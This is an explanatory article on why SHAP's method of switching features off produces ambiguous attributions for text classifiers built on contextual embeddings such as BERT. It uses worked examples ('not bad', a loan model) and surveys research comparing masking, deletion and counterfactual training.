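# Why SHAP's feature removal fails for contextual language embeddings

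## How SHAP switches features off, and what a contextual embedding is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of an input a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP for models of any kind in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, counted more than 29,000 citations of their paper.

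SHAP switches features off in many combinations and records how the output changes. For a table of customer data, this means hiding columns, and for text, it means removing words from their sentences. Current language models compute the vector for each word from the words around it, so removing one word also changes the vectors of the words that remain. Whether SHAP's values are still meaningful in that case depends on how the method handles an absent feature.

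### The Shapley value

The attributions are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, the study of how players should divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s. The calculation treats players as joining a group one at a time and credits each player with the change in the group's earnings when they join. This credit depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

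In SHAP the players are features. A coalition is the subset $S$ of features that stay on while the rest are off, and the value function $v(S)$ assigns each coalition a number, here the model's output when only the features in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is their number. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that doesn't contain $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the coalition's size. The term in brackets is the change in value from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $|F|!$ feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways.

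These weights add up to the same total for every coalition size, which matters a good deal for text. For a word in a twenty-word sentence, adding it to all nineteen other words counts for one twentieth of its score, and so does adding it to an empty coalition. Half of the score comes from coalitions that keep nine or fewer of the other nineteen words, and most of it comes from sentences with many gaps. Leave-one-out, a simpler attribution method, removes one feature from the full input and records the change, so it never uses a sentence with more than one gap.

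Twenty words have $2^{20}$ coalitions, about a million, so in practice Lundberg and Lee estimate SHAP values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, for instance, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for sampled coalitions.

### From a coalition to an input

A coalition is only a list of features, and a model needs an input. Most models require all their features to make any prediction, which is why, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee explain in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), withholding one takes a convention. SHAP's convention is a conditional expectation:

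$$v(S)=E[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input being explained, $X$ an input drawn at random from the data, and $x_S$ the values of $x$ on the features in $S$. The formula averages the model's output over all inputs that match $x$ on the features in $S$. This average is the best guess at the output for someone who knows only those features.

Lundberg and Lee describe the same step as a mapping. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros marks which features are present, and a function $h_x$ converts it into an input for the model. A vector of all ones gives back the original input. The effect of a zero depends on the kind of data. For a model that takes only word counts as input, a zero sets the count of that word to zero. For images, in the older explanation method LIME, a zero replaces a patch with an average of the neighbouring patches.

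The conditional expectation is hard to compute, because it calls for the distribution of the hidden features given every possible set of visible ones. Lundberg and Lee offer two shortcuts. The first treats the features as independent, so that values for the hidden features can come from any rows of a background dataset, whatever the visible features are:

$$v(S)\approx E_{X_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

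where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. The second assumes in addition that the model is linear, and puts the average of each hidden feature in its place. Covert and colleagues report that filling from background data is the default in the SHAP software. They call independence a rough approximation, and add that the two assumptions together rarely hold in practice.

### A loan model with two columns

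The shortcut is still workable on tabular data, and an invented example shows why. A bank's model takes a customer's income and debt, each either high or low, and outputs how much the customer may borrow, in thousands of euros: 100 for high income and low debt, 60 for high income and high debt, 40 for low income and low debt, and 20 for low income and high debt. Half of the bank's past applicants had high incomes, and 80% of those had high debt, compared with 20% of the low earners. The customer who wants an explanation has high income and low debt, and may borrow 100.

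When SHAP keeps the income and switches the debt off, the conditional expectation averages the model's output over past applicants with high incomes, 80% of whom had high debts, which gives 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. The shortcut ignores the link between income and debt and draws debts from all applicants, half of whom had high debts, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

| Features kept | Conditional expectation | Filled from background data |
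|---|---|---|
| none | 52 | 52 |
| income | 68 | 80 |
| debt | 52 | 70 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

Two features can join in two orders. Averaging over both orders gives income 32 and debt 16 under the conditional expectation, and 29 and 19 under the shortcut. Both pairs add up to 48, the difference between the average loan and this one.

The shortcut has changed each score by three thousand euros, and researchers disagree about which way of filling in missing features gives the better explanation. With either method, though, the model receives realistic inputs, because each gap is filled with a debt that some applicant had. The resulting row, with a high income and a high debt, describes a plausible applicant, and the training data contained rows like it. The income value still means "high" whatever the other columns contain.

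Tables can fail this test too. If a table has columns for age and years in work, filling them independently will eventually produce a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment. Such a row is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data, so training did not constrain the model's output for it. In many tables, these rows are a minority.

### Three properties, and what they leave open

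Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the value of the empty coalition to sum to the model's output; in the loan case, 52 + 32 + 16 = 100. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in a first, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the second is not lower. They prove that, for a given mapping $h_x$, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

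The theorem needs a repair because Van Batenburg constructed a rival method that also has all three properties. It fixes a single order of the features and credits each one only for its change in that order, so it can give scores of 2 and 1 to two features that contribute identically. Van Batenburg excluded it by adding a fourth property, symmetry, which requires equal scores for features with equal contributions. Van Batenburg also restricted symmetry, consistency and the formula to the features present in the input. When every feature is present, as in an ordinary sentence, the formula above still holds.

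Of the three names, "missingness" is the most likely to mislead, because the property concerns only features that were missing before the explanation began, such as a failed measurement, and not features that SHAP switches off. A sentence to be explained has all its words, so the property holds trivially and places no condition on what the model receives in place of a word that SHAP has removed. Local accuracy and consistency place no such condition either, since they govern only how to divide the numbers $v(S)$, whatever those numbers are. Even if the model received gibberish for every coalition except the full sentence, the attributions would still satisfy every axiom and sum to the right total.

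Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it studies, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. Suppose SHAP explains a classifier that judges film reviews. The behaviour under study is the probability of "positive", and the summary is the Shapley value. Both carry over easily from loans to reviews. The problem is the removal method, because reviews have no obvious equivalent of replacing one customer's debt with another's.

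The summary has a separate weakness, which is easy to confuse with the removal problem but would remain even if removal were perfect. Under the conditional expectation in the loan table, income alone adds 16, low debt alone adds nothing, and the two together add 48. The remaining 32 is an interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two features, giving income a score of 32 and low debt a score of 16. A reader who sees only those scores can't tell that the features interacted.

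### Tokens and their vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer", for example, one common tokenizer keeps the ordinary words whole but splits the city's name into "Lei" and "##den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). If SHAP treats tokens as features, some coalitions will contain "##den" without "Lei", leaving a word fragment that people don't write on its own.

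The model represents each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe use static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues illustrates the drawback with "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money" and "The swimmer sat on the river bank", where a static embedding gives "bank" the same vector in both sentences. *Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) lists the words whose GloVe vectors are closest to that of "bank". The list mixes finance and river words, and it is the same for a financial sentence and a riverside one.

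A contextual embedding is a vector that the model computes for a token from the whole text, so it changes when other tokens change. BERT, a 2018 language model, produces contextual embeddings. In *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), a search for the nearest neighbours of "bank" in a sentence about fetching money returned six sentences, all about financial banks. The same search from a sentence about a swimmer returned six sentences about rivers, canals and streams.

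A word's vector changes with context even when the word is unambiguous. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, collected the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 gave to the same word in different sentences. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of their variation in every layer of all three models, so very little of a word's vector is determined by the word alone. Words such as "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have competing senses, were among those whose vectors varied most. Ethayarajh compared whole sentences with one another, so the figure does not measure how far a vector moves when one word is removed from an otherwise unchanged sentence.

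### One step of attention

The mechanism that mixes the words is attention, the core of the transformer, the architecture behind BERT, GPT-2 and most language models since. As *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines the operation, the model compares a vector for the token it is updating, the query, with a vector for each token in view, the keys. Each comparison yields a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

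$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The updated vector is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is a further vector that carries the content of token $j$.

When a model updates the vector for "bank" in "the river bank", it might put weight 0.1 on "the", 0.6 on "river" and 0.3 on "bank" itself. Deleting "river" can leave the other two tokens' scores unchanged, but their weights must again sum to one, so they rise to 0.25 and 0.75. In general, deleting a token with weight $\alpha$ multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2.5 here. The new vector for "bank" therefore loses the contribution of "river" and contains 2.5 times as much of everything else. Replacing "river" with another token only partly avoids this, because the substitute gets its own weight and adds its own content.

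That rescaling holds only for the first layer, and only if we ignore the word-order information the model adds to each embedding. The next layer computes its queries, keys and contents from vectors that have already changed, so its scores change too. The versions of BERT and GPT-2 that Ethayarajh studied have twelve layers. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to those on both sides, so deleting one can change every vector in the sentence. In a decoder such as GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a deletion changes only the vectors after it.

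### What this does to a coalition

None of this invalidates the Shapley formula. SHAP treats the model as a closed box, so the formula still holds when inner layers mix features, as a neural network that assesses loans does with income and debt. SHAP also does not require the model to be additive, meaning that its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature (a later proof shows that transformers are not additive). If every coalition of words had a trustworthy $v(S)$, the Shapley values would be well defined and would sum correctly, however much the vectors changed inside the model.

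The difficulty is getting a trustworthy $v(S)$. Suppose SHAP keeps "The", "swimmer" and "bank" from the riverside sentence and, using the independence shortcut, fills the four gaps with the words in the same positions in the sentence about money. The model receives "The swimmer to go to the bank". Combining one customer's high income with another's debt produced a plausible applicant, but this combination is not a plausible sentence, and "bank" could now just as easily mean the building. Deleting the four words instead gives "The swimmer bank", which is no better. Both versions keep the token "bank" but remove the river context that settled its meaning, so the output no longer reflects "bank" as the original sentence used it.

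Covert and colleagues require that the result of removing features not depend on the values of those features. They rule out blurring parts of an image for this reason, because a blurred image still contains information about the original. Running the whole sentence and then erasing only the contextual embedding of "river" fails the same requirement, because the embedding of "bank" still contains information about "river". A word must therefore be removed before the model computes its contextual embeddings, which changes every embedding that depended on that word.

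Two years before BERT, Lundberg and Lee (2016) described treating words as switches in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short forerunner of the SHAP paper. In their example, a model's inputs are word embeddings, and a vector of ones and zeros records which words are known to be present. With static embeddings, hiding one word leaves the vectors of the others unchanged. Extending the example to contextual embeddings requires assuming that, for every subset of the words, there is an input that makes the model output what it would predict knowing only those words. The loan model came close to meeting the equivalent assumption for its features.

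## A worked example: the two words "not bad"

The review "not bad" is about the shortest text in which removing one word changes the meaning of the other. In this invented example, a model scores text for positive sentiment, with zero as neutral, and gives the review a 2. To explain that score, SHAP needs a value for each of the four coalitions. The simplest removal method is deletion, where the model reads only the remaining words. Suppose the model then gives −1 to "not", −3 to "bad" and 0 to an empty text.

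The words can join in two orders. If "not" joins first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, and "bad" then moves it from −1 to 2. If "bad" joins first, it moves the score from 0 to −3, and "not" then moves it from −3 to 2. Each Shapley value is the average of a word's two changes:

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(-1)+5\bigr]=2\qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(-3)+3\bigr]=0$$

The two values sum to 2, as local accuracy requires. They give "not" all the credit for the favourable score and "bad" none.

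"Bad" lowers the score by three points when it joins an empty text and raises it by three when it joins "not", so its average contribution is zero. Someone who saw only the zero would probably conclude that the word didn't matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives this as the standard reading, that a value of 0 indicates no contribution, though the paper argues against trusting such scores. The Shapley axioms do not support this reading. The dummy axiom requires a zero for any player who never changes the value, but a player can also get a zero when its changes cancel out, as they do for "bad".

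### The same review with a mask token

Now we change only the removal method, replacing each absent word with [MASK], the token BERT-style models use as a placeholder for a hidden word. Suppose "not [MASK]" and "[MASK] bad" both score −2, and "[MASK] [MASK]" scores 0.

| Words kept | Value with deletion | Value with [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −2 |
| bad | −3 | −2 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2 |

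Each word now changes the score by −2 when it joins first and by +4 when it joins second, so both Shapley values are 1. The explanation has changed from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, although the model still gives the review the same score.

Subtracting one Shapley value from the other shows why:

$$\phi_{\text{not}}-\phi_{\text{bad}}=v(\text{not})-v(\text{bad})$$

The model's outputs for the full review and the empty text determine the total, and its outputs for the two one-word fragments determine how SHAP divides it. If a removal method gave −5 for "not" alone and −1 for "bad" alone, SHAP would assign −1 to "not" and 3 to "bad", making "bad" the only reason for the favourable score. The total was known before SHAP ran, so the explanation adds only the division, which depends on the model's response to two texts that the reviewer didn't write.

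Researchers use both masking and deletion for much the same task. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) explained a film-review classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and masked the absent words. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) explained the same kind of classifier but deleted the absent words, which shortens the sentence. Both papers test how well an algorithm estimates scores, and any value function will do for that purpose. But the choice matters to someone who wants to know why the classifier rated a review positive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls the choice complex because every masking method has a weakness, then adopts a [MASK] token as the standard option for text.

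### Undefined, unfamiliar, or about something else

A fragment can be a poor stand-in for "the review without this word" for three different reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

The model's score for "not" alone may have no defined meaning. A firm can send any group of employees to work and count the profit, so every coalition of employees has a value. But the word "not" has no sentiment of its own. People asked to rate it would have to guess the rest of the phrase, and "not good" and "not bad" have opposite sentiments. So there is no correct rating to compare with the model's −1, and a better model would not change that. SHAP does define this score as the average output over all texts that have "not" in that position, but neither deleting the other word nor replacing it with a mask token computes that average.

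The comparisons that SHAP averages have the same problem. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) treat each change in value as the answer to a question of the form "why this rather than that?". They doubt that averaging over all such questions gives a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others. An English speaker would contrast "not bad" with "bad" but wouldn't contrast "not" with no words at all, and SHAP gives this second contrast half the weight in the score for "not".

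A fragment may also be out-of-distribution, which depends on the model's training and not on whether the text makes sense. A person can read "[MASK] bad" as a phrase with a word blanked out, but a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews has not been trained on sentiment-labelled text containing [MASK]. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses the mask token as its example of a value unseen in training, and calls the resulting explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect one kind of information from them and get another. Conversely, if a classifier were trained on labelled fragments, "not" would be in-distribution, but its label would still be arbitrary.

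A model's builder can also exploit such inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the odd ones Kernel SHAP generates. The explanations therefore looked fair.

The fragment "bad" has neither fault. One-word reviews exist, everybody understands this one, and −3 is a reasonable score for it. But "bad" means something different in "not bad", and that information is lost when the effects are summarised as one score per word. With deletion, the separate effects of the two words are −1 and −3, which sum to −4, while together they add 2, so the interaction is 6. The Shapley value gives each word half of the interaction, which raises "not" from −1 to 2 and "bad" from −3 to 0. With the mask token, the separate effects change to −2 and −2, but the interaction is still 6, and both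 words end up at 1. The interaction is the largest effect in either version, yet neither pair of scores shows it. Two mildly favourable words that don't interact at all could also score 1 and 1.

*SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review of 41 methods, calls it an oversimplification to measure only each word's individual effect in a text, because words interact strongly. Fumagalli and colleagues found an example in their film classifier. The text calls a film gruesome and continues, "But it's not bad. If you like Hannibal, you'll love this." They used an interaction index, which scores groups of words as well as single words, and the pair "not" and "bad" received a highly positive score.

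Better removal would not restore the lost information. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with an example that has two features, each 0 or 1. All four inputs are legitimate, so the averages are exact. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input where both are 1, the output can change only if the first feature changes. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is 1/4. The first gets 0 because adding it first raises the expected output by 1/4 and adding it second lowers the expected output by 1/4.

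Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, so they keep Shapley's formula but propose a new $v$ based on whether the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction. For the two-word review, a simple rule of this kind would set $v(S)$ to 1 if the kept words guarantee a favourable score and to 0 otherwise. Only the two words together do, so each would get 1/2. That removes the misleading zero, but it still reports a joint effect as two separate ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that a value function divides the credit evenly whenever it is zero except on the full input. In their example, a model multiplies independent inputs whose averages are zero, and every input gets the same score even if one is far larger than the others.

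### From two words to twenty

The problem persists in longer texts. Removing one word would leave plenty of context, but computing a Shapley value usually removes many, because every coalition size gets the same total weight. For each word in a twenty-word sentence, an average of 9.5 of the other nineteen words are missing, and four fifths of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least four are missing.

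"Bad" joins before "not" in exactly half of the possible orders, because reversing an order swaps which of the two words comes first. Half of the weight in the score for "bad" therefore comes from texts without "not", however long the review is.

The film review quoted above has seventeen words. Keeping eight of them might leave "is cannibal movie But bad you Hannibal love". This text has no agreed sentiment, resembles no review in the training data, and contains "bad" without "not", so it has all three difficulties. Finding out how much accuracy a classifier loses on such texts requires measurement.

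Of the million or so subsets of a twenty-word sentence, one is the sentence itself, twenty lack a single word, and 184,756 keep exactly ten. The Shapley value gives mid-sized subsets less weight than its main alternative in game theory, the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally. Under the Banzhaf value, the comparison with all the other words present counts for 1/524,288 of a word's score instead of 1/20, and the scores no longer have to sum to the right total.

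Sampling doesn't avoid the fragments either. Under Kernel SHAP's sampling weights, each feature is present with probability 1/2, as Fumagalli and colleagues note. For twenty words, those weights give about 15% of the probability to texts with one word missing and another 15% to texts with only one word left. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) used Kernel SHAP to explain image captions in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*. They could evaluate only a limited number of coalitions, so they chose those with the highest weights. Applied to a sentence, that rule would pick the nearly complete versions first, which is welcome, but also the isolated words, because their weights are identical.

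### Erasing a word after the model has read it

Erasing a word's contextual embedding after the model has read the whole review avoids giving the model odd text, but it distorts the scores. If we erased "not", the vector for "bad" would still be influenced by it, just as the vector for "bank" was influenced by "river".

Suppose the classifier's last step adds up one number per position, 0.5 from the position of "not" and 1.5 from the position of "bad". Erasing the vector for "not" leaves a score of 1.5, so "bad" counts as praise, although the word alone scored −3. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5, with no interaction between the positions. But the words had already interacted inside the model before the removal, and both numbers include the effect. The Shapley values therefore measure how much each position adds to the score in the last step, not how much each word contributed.

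Removal before the encoder can be incomplete too. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) found this in *What You Read is What You Classify*, using a transformer that classifies DNA sequences. They trained a second network to hide the parts of a sequence that the classifier doesn't need. This network multiplies each token's input embedding by a number between 0 and 1 before the transformer processes it. A fully masked sequence contains no information, so they expected roughly equal probabilities for all classes. They didn't get this result when the classifier used mean pooling, which averages the transformer's output vectors over all tokens. They had to apply the mask to the input embeddings and again to the transformer's output before the averaging. Classifiers that rely on the output of a single summary token did not need the second masking step.

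Their reason is that every token contributes a component to the average. Zeroing a token's input leaves its position in place, so the transformer still produces an output vector there. Masking only the output would remove that vector, but the other vectors would keep traces of the hidden token. Deleting the token leaves no empty position to average, though it moves the later words forward. The finding comes from DNA and a trained mask, so it doesn't measure any error in SHAP's scores for text, but mean pooling works the same way in a text classifier.

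Another of their results shows that a partly hidden token can still convey a lot of information. With fractional masks, the classifier's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) at the broadest level of classification was 98.39%, close to the 99.05% it reached on unmasked sequences. Accuracy fell to 76.42% when they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1. Like the rounded masks, SHAP either keeps a feature or removes it entirely.

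### What the axioms rescue

SHAP's defenders have a good reply that accepts all these facts about context. The Shapley axioms hold for any value function, including one with many interactions, and SHAP reruns the model on each partial text instead of reusing the vector that "bad" had in the full review. On this view, the −3 for "bad" alone is not an error, and SHAP has recorded the effect of context as the gap between −3 and 2.

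This reply answers the common objection that SHAP depends on features being independent. The Shapley formula works without that assumption, which is a shortcut for filling in the values of removed features. Cafagna and colleagues observe that all SHAP methods assume independence, whereas tokens often depend on one another in context, but they go too far in calling the assumption fundamental to the theory.

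The reply therefore justifies the arithmetic in both explanations of "not bad". Each pair of scores sums to 2. With the mask token, the two words make identical changes, so the symmetry axiom requires equal scores, and they are equal. With deletion, the changes differ, so the axiom doesn't apply. Another axiom, additivity, implies that averaging the two value functions averages the scores. This gives 1.5 and 0.5, a third explanation as sound as the other two, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing among the three. They also require a fixed $v(S)$, and *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of them can fail when a language model's output is sampled anew on each run.

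The reply does not settle what $v(S)$ measures. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the many ways of defining it give such different results that the uniqueness of the Shapley value becomes meaningless. In one example, a model computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In nearly all the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. A single very rare row has $x=5$ and $y=5$, with an output of 25. Either value is enough to identify that row, so under the conditional expectation the two inputs split the difference between 25 and the average equally, and $x$ gets about 11.25. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function $v$, which $x$ does change, although a reader would naturally apply it to the model.

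The score for "bad" has the same ambiguity. With deletion, $v(\text{bad})$ is the rating of a one-word review. With a mask token, it is the rating of a text with a placeholder in it. Under SHAP's own definition, it would be the average rating of all texts with "bad" in that position, including "not bad". Users who see a zero next to "bad" can't tell which of these values was used to calculate it, and they may not ask. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists working with interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

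## Five ways to blank out a word, and training a model to expect blanks

The SHAP library has a default removal method for text. According to the documentation, its text masker, the component that turns a coalition into a text, replaces each removed token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with three dots if the tokenizer has none. Another setting can replace a whole run of removed tokens with a single mask, so a gap of five words and a gap of one produce the same text.

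The masker produces one text per coalition, and the model's output for that text serves as $v(S)$, with no averaging over possible fillings.

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, has a different default. It replaces removed words with whichever token has the number 0 in the model's vocabulary, which is the unknown token in Llama 2, the padding token in BERT and an exclamation mark in GPT-2. The two libraries' default settings can therefore send the model different partial texts for the same review, and a difference of that kind changed the scores for "not bad".

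The default also puzzles some users. In a forum thread titled *SHAP Value [MASK] vs attention mask*, Ahmad asked whether it would be cleaner to keep the word in the text and stop the model from attending to it, or whether this would spoil the result because BERT wasn't trained with words hidden this way. A 2021 experiment is relevant to this question.

### Five removal methods

Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal compared five removal methods in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, the paper quoted earlier for the phrase "socially misaligned". Suppose we want to remove "not" from "The film was not bad".

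| Removal method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | All five words, but no token can attend to "not" |
| [MASK] token | "The film was [MASK] bad" |
| Deletion | "The film was bad" |
| Zero vector | Five positions, with zeros in place of the embedding of "not" |
| Sampled replacement | Several complete sentences in which a language model has guessed the missing word |

In every layer, the attention mask sets the removed token's attention weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one, as in the earlier calculation for "the river bank". Deletion also redistributes the removed token's weight, but it moves the later words forward, so "bad" becomes the fourth word. The attention mask keeps "bad" in fifth place, so the positions still show a gap. The zero vector also keeps the removed word's position, but fills it with an embedding that belongs to no word.

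Deletion happens to produce an ordinary review here, with the opposite verdict.

Hase and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base for two tasks. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each combination of model and task, they trained ten classifiers only on complete texts, each with a different random seed. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. The texts averaged about 24 tokens, so removing 80% left about five. SHAP's partial texts cover this whole range of removal rates.

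The attention mask and [MASK] did best. With BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. With RoBERTa, the margins reached 5.48 and 4.72 points. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on the same task. Sampled replacement often trailed the best method by more than 10 points. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or [MASK] for an ordinary classifier. SHAP's default is therefore a sound choice among the five for BERT-style models, and Ahmad's alternative is reasonable even though the models aren't trained on inputs with gaps.

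### What a drop in accuracy measures

The experiment uses accuracy as a proxy for how familiar a partial text is to the classifier. A classifier can do worse on a partial text because the text lacks information or because it is unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues remove the same share of random tokens under every method, so they attribute any difference in accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar the resulting texts are.

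That reasoning is sound for zero vectors, which give the classifier the same words in the same positions as [MASK] does. It is weaker for the other methods, because they don't all reveal the same things about the gap. A classifier given "The film was [MASK] bad" could in principle infer that a word is missing and might be "not". Nothing in "The film was bad" indicates a missing word. Labeling that sentence negative is correct for the text as given, but the experiment counts it as an error because the original review was positive.

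This affects sampled replacement most. If the language model fills the gap with "very", the classifier receives "The film was very bad", a familiar kind of sentence that gives the wrong verdict. Accuracy falls even though the text is not unfamiliar. Because the method is designed to produce texts that resemble real ones, its poor result is weak evidence that its texts are the least familiar of the five.

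The procedure also put sampled replacement at a disadvantage. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took the majority prediction across the ten partial texts. Sampled replacement was more than ten times slower, so they used only one set per text. A majority of ten is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so some of the 10-point gap must come from the voting. The paper gives no figure that separates the effect of voting from the effect of the replacement method.

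Voting also affects the results for the other methods. SHAP uses the model's output on each partial text separately, and a classifier would probably be less accurate on those individual texts than it was in the experiment.

### The random seed in the explanation

An earlier paper by Hooker and colleagues argued that when accuracy falls after features are removed, one can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the shift away from the training data. Hase and colleagues disagree. They argue that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. A model trained on partial texts might have predicted something else, but it would be a different model.

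Their own argument concerns what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that "bad" was important expects the score to reflect how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. But if a partial text resembles nothing in the training data, then no data shaped the model's output for it. The output depends instead on the random seed, which determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and on choices the designer made before training, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. The score therefore depends on these things too, which readers don't expect.

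They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The [MASK] method explains the model's output for a word by comparing it with the output for a lone [MASK], which never occurred in training. Suppose two such models differ only in their random seed. Both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives [MASK] a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. "Great" then gets a score of 0.65 from the first model and 0.15 from the second, although the two agree on every word in the dictionary.

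In a longer text, the effect spreads across several words. Suppose a different seed raises the model's output for "not [MASK]" by one point and changes nothing else. In the explanation of "not bad", the Shapley value of "not" then rises by half a point and that of "bad" falls by half a point. The values still add up to the correct total, so a reader couldn't detect the change from the explanation alone.

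The reply to Hooker and colleagues is right about causes, but it doesn't fully answer what SHAP users want to know, which is what "not" contributed. When the output changes for "The film was [MASK] bad", the change combines the effects of removing "not" and inserting [MASK], so in that sense the old ambiguity remains.

The experiments also don't directly test the argument about seeds. They report accuracy and the quality of explanations, but not how much the explanation of one text varies from seed to seed, although ten seeds per setting would have allowed it. Some of this variation wouldn't be a fault. Models trained with different seeds differ somewhat even on ordinary texts, and if two of them really do weigh "bad" differently, their explanations should differ. The objection applies only to variation that comes from outputs that no training data constrained.

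### Training on blanked inputs

If the trouble is that the model has never encountered partial texts, one can put partial texts into its training. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, the procedure

1. picks at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens,
2. chooses that many tokens at random and blanks out the rest with one of the removal methods,
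3. gives the partial text the same label as the complete one, and
4. adds it to the batch next to the complete text.

Training then proceeds as usual on batches twice the size. The added copy of a twenty-token review might keep only one, two, four or ten of its tokens.

The third step looks like a mistake. "Not bad" is a positive review, so the classifier may have to learn from "[MASK] bad" with the label "positive". Hase and colleagues answer that the best a model can do with such examples is to predict from the evidence it has, allowing for what might be missing. An invented case shows how this comes about. Suppose "[MASK] bad" turns up a hundred times in training, 85 times from negative reviews ("so bad", "very bad") and 15 times from positive ones ("not bad"). If the classifier gives this text a probability $p$ of being positive, its average loss is

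$$-0.15\ln p-0.85\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=0.15$. So training pushes the output towards the share of positive reviews among all those that match the visible words. That is the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition, with reviews in place of loan applicants (strictly, it averages the labels, and SHAP averages the model's outputs, but the two agree if the model's probabilities are accurate). Ordinary training puts no such pressure on the output for "[MASK] bad".

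For BERT on SNLI, Hase and colleagues trained ten such classifiers with each removal method except sampled replacement, which was too slow. Accuracy on partial texts rose by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training, and the differences between the methods almost vanished. The largest difference they report was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. For models trained this way, they recommend deletion as well as the attention mask and [MASK].

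This result is better evidence than the five-method comparison that unfamiliar input lowers accuracy. Both classifiers receive partial texts made in the same way, with the same amount of information, so missing information can't explain the gain. The ordinary classifier scored up to 22.9 points lower because it had never learned to work from partial texts.

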